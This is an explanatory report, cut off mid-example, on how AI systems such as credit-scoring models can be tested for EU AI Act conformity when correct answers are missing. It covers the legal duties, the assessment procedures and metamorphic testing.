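# Testing AI Systems for Conformity Assessment When Correct Answers Are Unavailable

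## What does it mean to test an AI system without known correct answers?

Conformity assessment establishes whether a product meets its legal requirements before it goes on sale. Manufacturers of lifts, toys and medical devices have long had to complete one, and the European Union's AI Act extends this duty to certain AI systems. Testing supplies much of the evidence. Testers usually run the system on inputs whose correct answers are on record and count how often its outputs match those answers. This method does not work for many of the systems the Act covers, because the correct answers are not on record. For instance, no one knows whether a person whom a bank turned away would have repaid the loan.

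Software testers faced this difficulty, which they call the oracle problem, long before machine learning became common. Since the late 1990s, they have partly worked around it by checking whether a system's outputs for related inputs are consistent with each other, without checking whether any single output is correct.

### The people and the terms

The AI Act places its strictest duties, short of a ban, on high-risk AI systems, which include those that score people's creditworthiness. Most of these duties fall on the provider, the person or body that develops a system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The assessor is whoever judges the evidence, which may be the provider's own reviewers, a public authority, or a notified body (an independent organisation that a member state has designated to carry out assessments).

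The AI Act, as marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines testing data as data for an independent evaluation that confirms a system's expected performance before it reaches the market. It defines performance as the system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. Neither definition mentions correct answers. The amending regulation of July 2026, whose official text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), did not change these definitions or those of provider and conformity assessment.

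Testers have their own vocabulary. A test oracle is any means of deciding whether an output is correct. ISO/IEC (2020), the two international bodies that write most technical standards for computing, give three examples in a report on testing AI-based systems: a specification, a comparison with a similar program, and a human expert. For machine learning the commonest oracle is a labelled dataset, where a label is the recorded correct answer for one input. Accuracy is then simple arithmetic:

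accuracy = number of correct outputs ÷ number of outputs checked

A system that gets 920 of 1,000 labelled cases right has an accuracy of 92% on those cases. Robustness is the ability to keep performing as required when inputs or conditions vary. A system might score 92% on clean application forms but far less on forms with typing errors.

A label is a recorded answer, and records can be wrong. A later standard from ISO/IEC (2025) notes that ground truth, the usual name for the answers in a labelled dataset, need not match the real-world value. Other oracles can also be wrong. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* describes an oracle as a useful but fallible tool, which can lead a tester to pass a program that did something wrong (a miss) or fail one that behaved properly (a false alarm). A test with labels is therefore not a perfect standard against which to judge other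 methods. Its errors come from the people and processes that produced the labels, and an assessor can at least investigate those.

### Programs that Weyuker called non-testable

In "On Testing Non-Testable Programs" (1982), the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker challenged the assumption, made in most 1970s writing on software testing, that a tester could tell right output from wrong. She called a program non-testable if it has no oracle, meaning a way to decide whether its output is correct, or if an oracle exists in principle but the tester would need an extraordinary amount of time to decide.

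Some of the programs she had in mind are written to find an answer that nobody knows yet, and would not be needed if the answer were known. Others produce so much output that no one can verify all of it. She also included cases where the tester misunderstands what the program should do and so compares its output with the wrong thing.

She suggested that testers independently write a second program, which she called a pseudo-oracle, run both programs on the same inputs and investigate any disagreement. They could also try simplified inputs whose answers they knew. She wanted the documentation of a tested program to state how the tester had determined that the results were correct or acceptable. An assessor of an AI system needs much the same information today.

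The problem has not gone away. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines it as the challenge of distinguishing the desired behaviour for a given input from potentially incorrect behaviour, and notes that a human has to make the judgement where no automated oracle exists. The 2020 ISO/IEC report treats it as the main challenge in testing AI-based systems. *Systematic Testing for Complex Systems in the Absence of Oracles*, by Christakis, gives a current example of the problem Weyuker described. A program analyser is a tool that examines other software for faults, and deciding whether its verdict is correct often means solving the same problem the analyser was built to solve approximately.

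With machine learning, the correct output can depend on facts about the world that the tester doesn't have, a problem that was not central in 1982. Physics and the specification fix the correct output of a program that computes the stresses in a bridge, though it may be hard to calculate. A credit-scoring system has no specification that fixes the correct output for a given applicant. Its developers fitted it to past data, and the correct output depends on what the applicant later does, which the tester cannot find out by calculating more carefully.

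### Four reasons why labels are missing

Sometimes the correct answer is never observed. When a bank refuses an applicant, it cannot observe whether she would have repaid, because the loan was never made. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a missing-data problem built into lending, since lenders see the repayment behaviour only of the people they accept.

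Sometimes the correct answer becomes available only after a long delay, as when a lender waits to see whether an accepted borrower repays. In the loan data that Kozodoi and colleagues studied, a borrower counted as a bad risk after at least three consecutive months of delinquency, so even a very small loan takes months to show its outcome. A twenty-five-year mortgage may take decades. A provider that wants to sell a mortgage-scoring system today has to test it on loans that lenders granted years ago, in a different economy.

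In other cases an expert could label any one output but not enough of them. For example, a caseworker can check an answer from an assistant, built on a large language model, that answers questions about entitlement to social benefits. But Terragni (2026) argues in *From Untestable to Testable* that such models react strongly to the wording of a question and that their failures can be rare and subtle, so confidence often requires tests on millions of inputs. He says that hiring enough annotators is expensive and often infeasible. He gives no costs, but a rough calculation supports him. At one minute per answer, checking a million answers would take about 16,700 hours, or roughly ten years of one person's full-time work, and questions of benefits law would probably take longer. He also notes that developers who adapt a ready-made model no longer need to gather labelled data for training, so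 they usually have none for testing either.

Finally, the experts may disagree. Two experienced examiners can mark the same essay differently without either making a mistake. Terragni observes that human labellers may not agree on what counts as correct when an open-ended output has several acceptable answers. A provider can still use the majority view or the average mark as the label, but accuracy then measures agreement with a convention. An accuracy of 85% on a task where examiners agree with one another 85% of the time therefore means something different from the same figure on a task with settled answers.

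A provider can close some of these gaps by paying for more of a caseworker's time or waiting for loans to mature. Neither resolves disagreement between examiners, because collecting more opinions only measures the disagreement more precisely. A provider can find out whether a refused applicant would have repaid only if somebody lends that applicant the money.

### A credit-scoring system

Suppose a provider develops a credit-scoring system and sells it to consumer lenders. The system takes details from an application, such as income, employment, existing debts and the sum requested, and estimates the probability that the applicant will default. The lender sets a cut-off and refuses applicants who score above it. When errors are counted, a score above the cut-off is treated as a prediction of "will default" and a score below it as "will repay". To test the system, the provider obtains past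 applications from a lender. The lender used an older scoring model to decide those applications, and only the accepted ones have labels.

Say there are 1,000 applications, of which the lender accepted 400, and the new system predicts the outcome correctly for 360 of the 400. The provider can truthfully report an accuracy of 90% on its labelled test set. Accuracy over everyone who applied is a weighted average:

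accuracy on all applicants = 0.4 × accuracy on the accepted + 0.6 × accuracy on the refused

Accepted applicants contribute 0.36 to the overall figure. Refused applicants contribute an unknown amount between 0 and 0.6, so from the labelled data alone, the overall figure could be anywhere between 36% and 96%. A larger sample of accepted applicants would make the 0.36 more precise but would not reduce the uncertainty about refused applicants. The test set also contains no one whom the older model wrongly refused, so the provider cannot check whether the new system repeats that mistake, which is the one applicants have most reason to care about.

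The lack of labels for refused applicants matters more because they differ from accepted ones. Monedo, which made small consumer loans in Spain, granted 1,967 loans without scoring the applicants, in order to collect labels for the whole range of people who apply. Kozodoi and colleagues, several of whom had worked there, compared these borrowers with the 39,579 whom Monedo had accepted after scoring. They found that 39% of the scored borrowers were bad risks, compared with 66% of the unscored ones. Collecting the labels therefore meant making about 1,300 bad loans, which explains why very few studies of lending have had labels like these.

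The same researchers measured the error that comes from testing a credit scoring model without the applicants who were refused. They first simulated a market in which 70% of applicants were bad risks and the lender accepted 15%. When tested on accepted applicants, the model appeared able to select a group of borrowers of whom only 1.4% would default. On a representative sample of applicants, the share was about 21%. Testing on accepted applicants also made the model look better than it was on Monedo's real data, but the gap was smaller. The estimated default rate was typically off by 3.6 percentage points, against a true value of around 24%. The simulated lender was far more selective than Monedo, which accounts for some of the difference. Results from a single lender of very small loans also don't show how large the error would be for mortgages.

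Statisticians can correct for part of this, depending on how the lender made its decisions. If the lender relied only on information in the application file, then accepted and refused applicants with identical files should default at the same rate. Statisticians can then, in principle, use the outcomes of accepted applicants to estimate those of refused applicants, at least where the two groups overlap. This method fails if staff overruled the model because of something outside the file. Kozodoi and colleagues give the example of an employee who sees a court judgment for debt and refuses someone the model would have accepted. They add that it is difficult in practice to tell which situation a lender is in, because the outside information is not in the data.

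Another approach is to use a substitute label. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), a study of consumer credit in the United States, follows refused applicants' credit reports and uses their record on other credit products to measure the risk that the original lender never observed. Refused applicants defaulted more often across those products. This record provides information about people whose repayment behavior would otherwise be unobserved, but missing a credit card payment is not the same as defaulting on the refused loan, and the refusal may have changed the applicant's finances.

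### Right outputs and consistent outputs

The provider can still find some of the system's errors on the 600 applications without labels. It can make two copies of one application that differ only in the order of the applicant's two bank accounts, which has no bearing on repayment. If the system predicts "will repay" for one copy and "will default" for the other, one of those predictions is wrong, whether or not the applicant would have repaid. Because this check doesn't need labels, the provider can run it on all 600 refused applications as easily as on the accepted ones.

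Christakis describes this move as shifting correctness from individual runs of a program to relations between runs, and calls these relations necessary. They are necessary in the logical sense that every correct system satisfies them, so a system that breaks one is incorrect. But a system can satisfy them and still be incorrect. For example, if both copies of the application receive "will repay", both predictions may be false.

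A system that predicts "will repay" for every applicant would pass the bank-account check, but it would have been right for only 34% of Monedo's 1,967 unscored borrowers. Assessors are unlikely to meet a system that crude, but subtler errors could also go undetected. For example, a system might overstate the risk of every self-employed applicant by the same amount because its training data came from a bad year for small businesses. It would still pass the check, because it would give two copies of a self-employed person's application the same inflated risk estimate.

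That a system's outputs are correct and that they are consistent with one another are therefore separate claims that need separate evidence. A tester needs labels or some other oracle to compare outputs with the world, but can compare outputs with each other using only a rule about how they should be related and good grounds for believing that rule. Those grounds are also a matter of human judgement. For example, if the first account listed were usually the one that receives the applicant's salary, the order might carry information, and a difference between the two predictions would no longer prove an error.

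Consistency is closer to robustness than to accuracy, because both consistency and robustness concern what happens when an input changes. But consistency does not guarantee robustness, since a system that gives the same wrong answer before and after the change has not performed as required. A provider without labels can easily produce very large amounts of evidence of consistency, and the assessor has to decide how far it can substitute for evidence that the outputs are right.

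## What test evidence does EU law require for a high-risk system?

The AI Act sets no minimum accuracy for any high-risk system. The provider chooses the metrics and thresholds, tests the system against them before sale, tells customers what accuracy to expect, and keeps the test reports. If the system scores creditworthiness, the provider also decides whether this evidence is sufficient.

The EU adopted these duties in 2024 and amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendments that matter for testing include later dates of application, a wider legal basis for using sensitive data to detect bias, and a power for the Commission to limit some duties for products that other safety laws already cover.

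### Metrics and thresholds set in advance

Article 9 of the AI Act, in its 2024 wording, makes testing part of risk management. The provider must test the system to find suitable measures against its risks, and to make sure that it performs consistently for its intended purpose and meets the Act's other requirements. Testing may happen at any stage of development, but some must happen before the system goes on sale. The provider must test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose.

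The Act does not define "metric" or "probabilistic threshold". A metric is a quantity that testers calculate from results, such as accuracy, and a threshold is the value it has to reach. "Probabilistic" most naturally means that the threshold tolerates some failures, or that it allows for the uncertainty of testing on a sample. For example, a provider might decide before testing that at least 85% of predictions must be right.

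This wording does not limit the provider to metrics that need correct answers. The check with reordered bank accounts in the credit-scoring example is a form of metamorphic testing. Each comparison is a relation test, and the share of relation tests that the system fails is its violation rate. The provider could decide in advance to require 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 1%. If it picks applications at random and finds no violations, it needs 299 relation tests, because a system with a violation rate of 1% would pass 299 in a row only about 5% of the time (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05).

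A provider that measures a violation rate of 3% and then sets its threshold at 5% has not tested against a threshold defined in advance. An assessor can detect this only if the provider dated both its thresholds and its results.

### Test data

Article 10 requires test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The provider must know where the data came from, how its staff prepared them and what they are supposed to measure. Labelling is only one example of preparation in the article, so a test set without labels is not automatically unlawful. But the provider must also identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance and work out how to address them.

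The credit-scoring provider has such a gap, because only accepted applications have labels. It can test on representative data without answers or on unrepresentative data with answers, and Article 10 does not settle which is better. The provider could reasonably use both and report the results separately.

The altered applications in a relation test probably also count as testing data, since the provider uses them to confirm how the system performs before sale. If so, they have to be relevant and representative, which would rule out a test suite made of applications that no real person could submit, such as one from an 18-year-old with thirty years of work history.

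Some relation tests for discrimination need sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health. The 2024 Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to process such data in exceptional cases, under strict safeguards, to detect and correct bias. According to Recital 9 of the Digital Omnibus, a new Article 4a extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems.

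### Accuracy and robustness

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in all three throughout the system's life. The provider must declare "the levels of accuracy and the relevant accuracy metrics" in the instructions for use. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which suggests that legislators did not consider the existing ones sufficient.

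The robustness duty is harder to test against. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Taken literally, this would oblige a provider to keep improving the system for as long as any improvement was possible. It could instead mean doing what a competent provider would do, but nobody has yet defined that in a form an assessor could apply. The article also does not specify which changes in input a system must withstand. A credit-scoring system that copes with typing errors may fail when inflation raises everybody's nominal income, and a provider cannot tell from Article 15 whether to test for that.

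Relation tests can supply evidence here because they show whether the output changes when it should not. It is less clear whether a failed relation test reveals an "inconsistency" in the sense of Article 15, because the word might refer to contradictory outputs or to contradictory data that reach the system from outside.

Article 13 requires the instructions for users to give the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity against which the provider tested the system and which users can expect, along with known circumstances that may affect that level. Robustness results therefore belong in the instructions too, although Article 15 requires a declared level only for accuracy.

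### The technical file

Annex IV lists what the provider must put in the technical documentation, the file on which any assessment depends. It includes:

- the validation and testing procedures, with the main characteristics of the data;
- the metrics for accuracy, robustness and potentially discriminatory impacts, with an explanation of why they suit the system;
- test logs and all test reports, which the responsible people must date and sign;
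- the overall expected accuracy for the intended purpose, and the accuracy for specific groups of people on whom customers will use the system.

The provider must also list the harmonised standards it applied. These are European standards that give a legal advantage once the Commission has cited them in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that applied none must instead describe in detail how it met the requirements and list any other standards it used.

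For relation tests, a useful file would record each relation, the reasons for expecting it to hold, how the provider altered the inputs, and how reviewers interpreted each violation. Annex IV does not explicitly require these details, but without them a reader could not interpret a violation rate such as 0.4%.

### Who examines the evidence

The Act has two assessment procedures of its own. Under internal control (Annex VI), the provider checks its own quality management system, meaning the documented processes by which it designs, tests and monitors its products. It also examines its own technical file and confirms that development followed it. Under Annex VII, a notified body examines the quality management system and the technical file. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) maps which systems take which route.

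| System | Procedure | Who examines the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring, education, employment, law enforcement and the other uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III | Internal control (Annex VI) | The provider |
| Biometrics, where the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider's choice of Annex VI or VII | The provider or a notified body |
| Biometrics, where those standards are missing or the provider has applied only part of them | Annex VII | A notified body |
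| High-risk systems in products such as lifts, toys and medical devices (Annex I, Section A) | The procedure in the product's own law, with the AI Act's requirements added | Usually a notified body |
| Systems in vehicles and other products in Annex I, Section B | None under the AI Act, until the EU amends the products' own laws | Not yet settled |

Special rules apply to biometric systems for police, immigration and asylum authorities.

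Under the 2024 wording of Annex VII, the notified body examines the technical file and gets full access to the training and test data where it needs them. It may require the provider to supply further evidence or run further tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy the notified body, it must carry out adequate tests itself, as appropriate. It can see the trained model and its parameters only after it has exhausted other reasonable ways to verify conformity and has given reasons for its request. It can also test the system again during later audits.

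When no labels exist, a notified body can still run relation tests on inputs it chooses, because these tests require only the ability to query the system. They may be the most useful independent tests available to it in that case.

Unfortunately, outside assessment applies mainly to biometric identification, which usually has good labels because testers can recruit people whose identity they know. (Emotion recognition, which also counts as biometrics, is an exception.) The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives exam scoring, CV sorting and credit scoring as examples of high-risk uses. All three can lack settled correct answers, yet providers assess these systems themselves.

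### Criticism from the German accreditation body

Jacobs and his three co-authors work at DAkkS, the German body that checks the competence of testing and certification organisations, but write in their own names. They argue that a single inspection is inconclusive for a system that continues to learn, or whose behaviour nobody can adequately predict. The assessor also has to know how the provider deals with unexpected behaviour and keep checking after the system is in use. Annex VII largely meets both demands, but Annex VI has only a one-time check of the quality management system, which the provider carries out itself.

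This criticism is especially strong where labels arrive late, because a provider that keeps collecting outcomes after the sale can replace weak evidence with real accuracy figures. The Act requires providers to monitor their systems after sale, but under Annex VI no notified body checks that a provider of credit-scoring software follows its monitoring plan.

Jacobs and colleagues found other gaps for AI systems inside products. Some product laws provide for an examination of the product but not of the manufacturer's quality management. Others exempt some risky products, such as most custom-made medical devices, from outside assessment. An AI safety component in such a device is therefore not classified as high-risk.

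The paper also examines the Commission's proposal for the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would have added an audit of quality management for AI systems in products, but deleted the sentence in Article 43(3) that gives assessors of those products the Annex VII powers over data and further tests. Under some product laws, an assessor could then have approved the provider's organisation without anyone outside that organisation testing the AI system. The paper covers the proposal and not the regulation as adopted, so a manufacturer should check the consolidated wording of Article 43(3) before relying on either version. According to Recital 5 of the adopted regulation, the Commission may also limit specific AI Act requirements for Section A products whose own laws already give equivalent protection.

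Accreditation bodies have an interest in outside assessment, since they accredit the organisations that would carry it out, but the gap in Annex VI is plain from the text of the Act. More outside assessment would also delay or deter useful systems, and the authors do not estimate by how much.

### When the duties start

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed the start dates set by the 2024 Act from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI systems in the products listed in Annex I. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

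Late standards were one reason for the delay. According to Recital 2 of the amending regulation, they made compliance more burdensome than expected, as did the slow creation of national authorities and assessment frameworks.

### The missing standard on accuracy and robustness

A harmonised standard could turn "an appropriate level of accuracy" into something a provider can check. According to the European Commission's request for these standards, if a system conforms to a standard cited in the Official Journal, authorities presume that it meets the requirements of Articles 9 to 15 which that standard covers. The Commission's *General FAQ* says the request to CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards organisations, covers ten areas, including accuracy and robustness.

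CEN and CENELEC have published neither standard, and a change in numbering can mislead anyone looking for them. In February 2026, the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) described a single draft, prEN 18229-2, that covered both accuracy and robustness. The drafters were about to send it to the Commission, ahead of a public enquiry. By July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet, listed Part 2 as "Transparency" and included no part on accuracy or robustness.

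Accuracy and robustness now have separate drafts. The German standards institute, DIN, lists Part 4 of the *AI trustworthiness framework*, on accuracy, and Part 5, on robustness, as projects that began on 4 August 2026. StandICT's page on the framework also lists accuracy as Part 4. DIN still lists Part 2 under its old title, "Accuracy and robustness", but its summary of that part covers only transparency, so a provider probably won't find rules on accuracy in that draft.

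Only one standard has completed the process, and it covers quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication in July as the first in support of the Act. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), a Spanish engineering news item, reports that the Commission announced its citation in the Official Journal on 19 October. Digital Policy Alert dates its entry into force to 14 October. A provider that follows the standard gains a presumption of conformity for its quality management processes, but not for the accuracy of any system.

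ETUC reported that the public enquiry on EN 18286 closed at the end of January 2026 with 1,288 comments and too few votes in favour. The standard was cited about eight and a half months later. If the accuracy and robustness drafts moved at the same speed, their enquiries would have to close by about mid-March 2027 for citation by 2 December. One precedent is a weak basis for a forecast, but providers of credit-scoring systems should plan for little or no time between the standards and the deadline.

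The delay also limits how providers of biometric systems can assess conformity. They can choose internal control only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. No standard for accuracy or robustness has been cited, so a provider that had to comply today could choose internal control only if the Commission had adopted common specifications instead.

Outsiders also can't easily find out what the drafts will contain because, according to ETUC, confidentiality rules cover all ongoing projects. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho raised the matter with the Commission on 27 November 2026.

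### What the international documents add

Two ISO/IEC documents deal directly with testing AI systems. TR 29119-11, the 2020 report already cited on the oracle problem, describes metamorphic testing as one of the techniques for AI-based systems. TS 42119-2, a 2025 specification, explains how to apply ISO/IEC's general software testing series to AI. The part of that series on test design techniques has included metamorphic testing since its 2021 edition. A provider that uses the method can therefore show that it is internationally recognized.

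Such recognition has limited legal weight. A technical report provides information but contains no requirements for a provider to meet. A technical specification can contain requirements, but ISO and IEC use this form for subjects that are still developing. Neither document gives a presumption of conformity under the AI Act, because the Commission has not cited them in the Official Journal. Adoption as a European standard would not be enough by itself. For example, according to ETUC, CEN and CENELEC planned to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems, without intending it to become a harmonised standard under the Act.

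The provider can still list the documents in the technical file among the other standards it applied. This helps to show that the provider used a recognised method, but not that it chose sound relations or that a violation rate of 0.4% is low enough.

### The Spanish robustness guide

AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, has published a more practical, non-binding guide to robustness, developed with participants in Spain's pilot scheme for testing the Act's rules. It was last revised in December 2025, before the Digital Omnibus and the renumbering of the standards, and still names prEN 18229-2 as the future basis for assessing accuracy and robustness.

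One of its examples is a system that detects false reports. The risk analysis found that particular words might push a report into the wrong category, and that classifying a true report as false would be especially serious, because the authorities would then not deal with it properly. AESIA suggests this test:

1. Select equal numbers of reports labelled true and false.
2. Take a broad, general list of Spanish words.
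3. Make new versions of each report by changing 5% of its words at random.
4. Study how the system's output for the new versions differs from its output for the originals.

This is metamorphic testing, although the example does not use the term. The relation being tested is that a small change in wording should not change the category. The test starts from labelled reports, but the comparison in the last step does not need the labels. A provider without labels could run it, but would not know whether a switch from "true" to "false" introduced an error or corrected one.

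The relation is doubtful because a random replacement can remove the word "not" or turn a stolen phone into a stolen car, and the correct category might then change. It can also produce text that no one would write. A human would have to review the violations to count the false alarms.

Random changes are also an inefficient way to find the fault AESIA is worried about. Suppose the output for a 200-word report depends on a single word. Changing 5% of the words replaces ten, so each new version has a 5% chance of replacing that word. Across 20 versions, the chance of replacing it at least once is about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰), and it takes about 60 versions to reach 95%. The reverse fault, in which adding a particular word triggers the wrong category, is much harder to find. If the list has 5,000 words and the tester draws ten at random, the chance of drawing the trigger word is about 0.2%. A tester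 who suspects certain words would do better to insert and remove them deliberately.

The example ends with an instruction to study the system's sensitivity, but sets no limit on the share of new versions that may switch category. Elsewhere in the guide, AESIA tells providers to choose the metric that best suits the intended purpose and risks, and in an example about staff promotions the design team sets the thresholds. Article 9 also leaves the thresholds to the provider. The guide has one much stricter example, in which an image classifier must recognise a car in every version of a picture that a tester produces by rotating the original five degrees.

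AESIA also recommends a cycle in which the provider sets objectives, plans and runs experiments, interprets the results and decides whether the system is robust enough. If it is not, the provider may add metrics, rethink the experiments or correct the analysis, and repeats the cycle until the system reaches the goal. This is sensible during development, but it weakens the results as evidence for an assessor, because repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely. A system with a violation rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing the 299-test check described above, but if the provider can run the check ten times, on a fresh sample each time, the chance of at least one pass rises to about 40%. The provider should therefore keep every test report, as Annex IV requires, and run the final test on data it has not used before.

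The promotion example also shows that a robustness test can easily end up relying on labels. AESIA proposes analysing the results with AUC and lift, which both measure how well a system ranks cases whose outcomes are known. For promotions, the available outcomes are usually managers' past decisions. A high score would therefore show that the system agrees with those managers, but not that it chooses the right people.

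### Declaring accuracy without correct answers

Article 15 requires a provider to declare a level of accuracy, which in ordinary usage is measured by comparing outputs with correct answers. The Act does not define accuracy or explain what a provider without correct answers should declare. The duty does not apply until December 2027, so authorities have not yet had to enforce any particular reading of it.

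The strictest reading, that a provider without correct answers cannot comply and must not sell the system, would be hard to reconcile with the legislators' choice to regulate credit scoring rather than ban it. They must have known that lenders do not observe whether refused applicants would have repaid, and this reading would keep almost every credit-scoring system off the market. The wording of Annex IV gives the strict reading some support, since the file must contain an overall expected level of accuracy and not only a test result. The strict reading might still be right for a system with no evidence of accuracy at all.

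A more workable reading allows the provider to declare accuracy for the cases it can check, as long as it says which cases those are. The credit-scoring provider could state that the system was right for 90% of the 400 applicants whom one lender had accepted, that outcomes are unknown for the 60% of applicants whom the lender refused, and that accuracy over all applicants could be between 36% and 96%. This fits Article 13, which requires the instructions to cover known circumstances that may affect the expected accuracy. It seems the best reading for a provider with some labels.

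The provider might instead measure accuracy against a substitute, such as the majority view of several examiners or an applicant's record on other loans. Article 15 refers to "relevant" accuracy metrics, which leaves room for this if the provider names the substitute and explains why it is relevant. If the only reference is a panel of three examiners who often disagree, it is honest to declare "85% agreement with a panel of three examiners" but not "85% accuracy". The provider can also use statistical estimates of accuracy, including those that use the system's own confidence in its outputs, on similar terms, but it must then declare the assumptions along with the figure.

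A provider can report a low violation rate in the instructions as evidence of robustness and use the rate as a metric under Article 9. The argument for declaring it as the system's level of accuracy is weak, because Article 15 treats accuracy and robustness as separate properties and a violation rate doesn't directly measure how many outputs are right.

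## How does metamorphic testing judge outputs without knowing the right answer?

Metamorphic testing began as a way to learn more from tests that a program had already passed. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) observed that testers usually set a test aside once its output looks right. They proposed building new tests from it to find faults it could have missed. These new tests often need no oracle, because the tester can compare the outputs with each other.

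One example is a program that solves systems of linear equations. Changing the order of the equations doesn't change the solution. A faulty version of the program solved a system of three equations correctly, but reported no solution when two of the equations were swapped. Substituting the first solution back into the equations would not have exposed the fault, because that solution was right.

The best-known example appears in a later paper, *Metamorphic Testing and Beyond* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2004), which describes a program that returns 0.8415 as the sine of 57.3 degrees. A tester without another way to calculate sines cannot tell whether this is right, but knows that sin(x) = sin(180° − x). The tester runs the program on 122.7 degrees and gets 0.8402. The two outputs should be equal, so at least one is wrong.

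The comparison does not show which output is wrong. A pocket calculator gives 0.8415 for both angles, so the program's output was correct for the original input and wrong for the new one.

### The definition

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, define a metamorphic relation as an implication:

Rᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)), where n ≥ 2

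- f is the system under test.
- x₁ to xₙ are the inputs, usually one source input and the follow-up inputs that the tester makes from it.
- f(x₁) to f(xₙ) are the system's outputs for those inputs.
- Rᵢ, the input relation, is the condition that the inputs have to meet.
- Rₒ, the output relation, is the condition that the outputs then have to meet.
- ⇒ means that if the left side is true, the right side must be true as well.
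- n is the number of runs, which is at least two.

For the sine program, Rᵢ is x₂ = π − x₁ and Rₒ is f(x₂) = f(x₁).

The formula applies only to inputs that satisfy Rᵢ. For instance, if a random replacement in AESIA's test changes what a report means, a change in the output is not a violation. Relation tests produce more false alarms on text than on numerical software, partly because no program can guarantee that a paraphrase keeps the original meaning, whereas a program can calculate π − x almost exactly.

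*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition, in which a single relation covers all the inputs and outputs together. The tester can therefore use the output for the source input when creating the follow-up input.

### The procedure

1. Choose a relation and write down why a correct system has to satisfy it.
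2. Take a source input, such as a real loan application without a label.
3. Make the follow-up input and check that it meets the input relation. Discard it if it does not.
4. Run the system on both inputs under the same conditions. With a language model, this means keeping the instructions the same and altering only the text that the model has to process.
5. Compare the outputs, using the output relation.
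6. Record a pass or a violation, and keep both inputs and both outputs so that a reviewer can later decide whether a violation is a false alarm.

Terragni points out that the first step only has to be done once. A computer can do most of the rest, so one relation and 10,000 unlabelled applications give 10,000 relation tests.

A tester needs several relations and varied source inputs, as Chen, Kuo and colleagues showed with a faulty sine program. The program gave correct outputs for five angles whose sines are well known. But when the researchers checked ten relations starting from those angles, they found violations in 25 of the 50 tests. Some relations held for all five angles, while others failed for four.

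Testers can also search for source inputs that are likely to cause violations. *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models* (2020) describes one such method for relations in which increasing an input must not move the output in the wrong direction. The method trains a simple decision tree to imitate the system, uses verification software to find violations in the tree, and then tries the same inputs on the real system. This is a good way to find faults, but the violation rate does not estimate how often violations occur among real applicants, because the method selects inputs that are likely to cause them.

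### Kinds of relation

The most common relations for text require the output to stay the same. Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations from 44 papers on language tasks. In many of them, the tester misspells a word, paraphrases a sentence or adds an irrelevant one, and the answer should not change. The check with reordered bank accounts uses the same kind of relation for credit scoring.

Other relations require the output to move in a stated direction, or at least not in the opposite one. For example, a borrower who pays later should not get a better credit score. *How to address monotonicity for model risk management?* (2023) reports a credit model that broke this rule. The model counted late payments separately by how late they were, and an applicant with a payment 30 to 59 days late could improve her score by waiting until it was 60 to 89 days late. The model satisfied the simpler relation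 that one more late payment must not improve the score, so a provider that tested only that relation would have missed the fault.

A relation can also require the outputs to differ. If a system marks both "claimants must report a change of address" and "claimants need not report a change of address" as true, it is wrong about one of them. Such relations are usually weak when the output is free text, because almost any change in the answer passes, including a change to nonsense.

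In some cases, the output must change in step with the input. Feng (2026), in *JevBench*, a set of 50 relations for models that return probabilities, gives the example of a model that decides which team should handle a customer's request. It assigns a probability of 0.70 to billing, 0.20 to engineering and 0.10 to customer retention. If the tester lists the teams in reverse order under neutral names, each probability should follow its team. In Feng's example they become 0.62, 0.24 and 0.14 instead. Feng measures the discrepancy as half the sum of the differences:

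½ × (0.08 + 0.04 + 0.04) = 0.08

Some relations need three or more runs. Chen, Cheung and Yiu use the example of a program that finds the shortest route between two points. Suppose it returns a route of length 34 from c to a, passing through b. The tester then runs the program from c to b and from b to a, and the two lengths must add up to 34. The tester can only learn from the first output that b is on the route, so this relation needs the broader definition.

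The rules of probability provide similar relations. In another of Feng's examples, a model gives a probability of 0.60 that a product feature is failing, 0.70 that the customer changed a setting, and 0.66 that both are true. These answers are inconsistent, because the probability that both are true cannot exceed 0.60, the lower of the two individual probabilities.

### A higher income and a higher risk

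Suppose the provider of the credit-scoring system tests this relation:

- Rᵢ: x₂ is the same application as x₁, but with a higher income.
- Rₒ: f(x₂) ≤ f(x₁), where f is the predicted risk of default.

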